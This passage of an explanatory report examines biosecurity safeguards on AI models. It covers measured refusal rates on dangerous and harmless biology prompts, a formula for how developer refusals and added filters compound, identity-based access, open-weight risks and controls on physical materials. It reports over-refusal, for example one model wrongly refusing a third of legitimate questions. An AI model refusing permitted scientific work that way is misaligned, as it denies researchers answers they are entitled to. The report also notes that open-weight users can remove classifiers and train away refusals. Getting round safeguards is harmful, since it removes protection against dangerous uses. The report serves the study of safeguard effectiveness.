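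An 85% reduction doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks were mistakes, or whether the new classifier missed dangerous requests more often. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement did not include the rate of either kind of mistake.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* measures both. Fifteen specialists with doctoral-level expertise wrote 542 prompts in three groups: 249 that a model should refuse for everyone, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless ones that it should always answer. SecureBio gave the prompts to 52 models from ten developers.

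The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, and the least cautious refused fewer than 10%. Wrongful refusals were much rarer. Many models answered every harmless prompt, and all answered at least 75%. Most wrongful refusals were of questions that bordered on dangerous work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became nearly 30% more likely to refuse dangerous prompts during the study without refusing more harmless ones, so better protection doesn't always make a model less useful to legitimate users.

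Wrongful refusals can be more common on other questions. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of the legitimate questions in a test of excessive caution, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. The question sets differ, and a set with more borderline questions will produce more wrongful refusals, so a single refusal rate is a poor measure of how much useful science a safeguard prevents.

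Mahato proposes measuring models with their safeguards in place and working out which safeguard caused each refusal. If P is the share of legitimate questions that the developer's own system refuses, and D is the share of the remaining questions that an added filter stops, the total is

I = P + (1 − P) × D

With P = 0.331 and D = 0.10, users lose about 40% of legitimate answers. No added filter can bring the total below 33.1%, because a filter can't restore an answer that the developer has already refused. Opus 4.8 would therefore exceed Mahato's limit of 20% with any added filter.

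In one of Mahato's studies, two of six combinations of model and filter passed. Both used Opus, and the added filters did not contribute to the result. Opus alone refused dual-use questions 55.3 percentage points more often than matching harmless ones, while one filter reduced that gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. On a new set of 104 pairs, both combinations still distinguished between the two kinds of question, but neither could meet the 20% limit on interference with harmless questions.

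"Safeguard-conditioned uplift" here means a change in test results, although the name suggests a change in what people can do. Mahato also could not find an automatic method that reliably judged how much dangerous content remained in an answer, and makes no claim about reduced biological risk. The idea would be more useful in a human trial with three groups: people with only the internet, people with an unrestricted model, and people with the model as the public gets it. Results from the second and third groups would show whether safeguards are needed and whether the existing ones are enough.

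If the danger comes from help with planning and diagnosis rather than from a small set of facts, a list of forbidden facts won't work well, because a dangerous project may consist mostly of questions that look ordinary on their own. Developers would then need to monitor whole conversations and pay more attention to who is asking.

Some AI developers are moving towards access based on identity. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme for trusted developers of biological defences. Verification lets legitimate scientists keep access to both a model's knowledge and its reasoning. But it depends on judging people's intentions, and a qualified scientist can also be dangerous.

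### Open-weight models and physical controls

Classifiers and identity checks work only while the developer runs the model. Once anyone can download its weights, a user can run it without the classifier and train away its refusals. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio also estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in capability, so safeguards on a closed model may delay access to a given ability by only a few months.

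For an open-weight model, the relevant measure is uplift without safeguards. The developer can't withdraw the weights if a new risk appears, so it also has to consider what people could add later, such as better tools or further training. A trial that is long enough for a closed model may be too short for an open one. Filtering the training data is one of the few protections that stay with the weights, but it limits what a model knows much more than how well it reasons.

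Under its framework, Google can release the weights of a model that has reached a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It can also take into account similarly capable models that are already public with weaker protection. Comparing a model with those already public is reasonable for a single release, but a series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each adds little to the one before. OpenAI avoids that problem when deciding whether a model is High by comparing it with the tools of 2021, a baseline that doesn't move as competitors release new models.

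Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because developers with the weakest protections could otherwise set the pace of development. For CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry secure models well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal them or reliably bypass their safeguards, a standard that is hard to reconcile with open release.

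Controls on physical materials don't depend on which model someone uses. Peppin and colleagues argue for assessing the whole chain of steps that leads to harm, of which a model's help is only one part. We can add a factor M to the earlier formula, for the chance that someone obtains the necessary materials:

P(success) = K × R × H × M

Suppose a model raises K × R × H from 8% to 20%. The chance of success then rises by 10.8 percentage points if M is 0.9, but by only 1.2 points if good controls reduce M to 0.1. The controls reduce the added risk by the same proportion whether the model supplied facts or reasoning. The factors may not be fully independent, though, because someone who plans better may also be better at obtaining materials.

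The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected such controls to reduce the risk substantially when combined with safeguards on models. They put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. Their median estimate fell to 0.4% with closed weights, protection against attempts to bypass safeguards, and a legal requirement for companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. That removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. The estimate covers all three measures together, so it doesn't show how much screening would achieve if capable open-weight models remained available.
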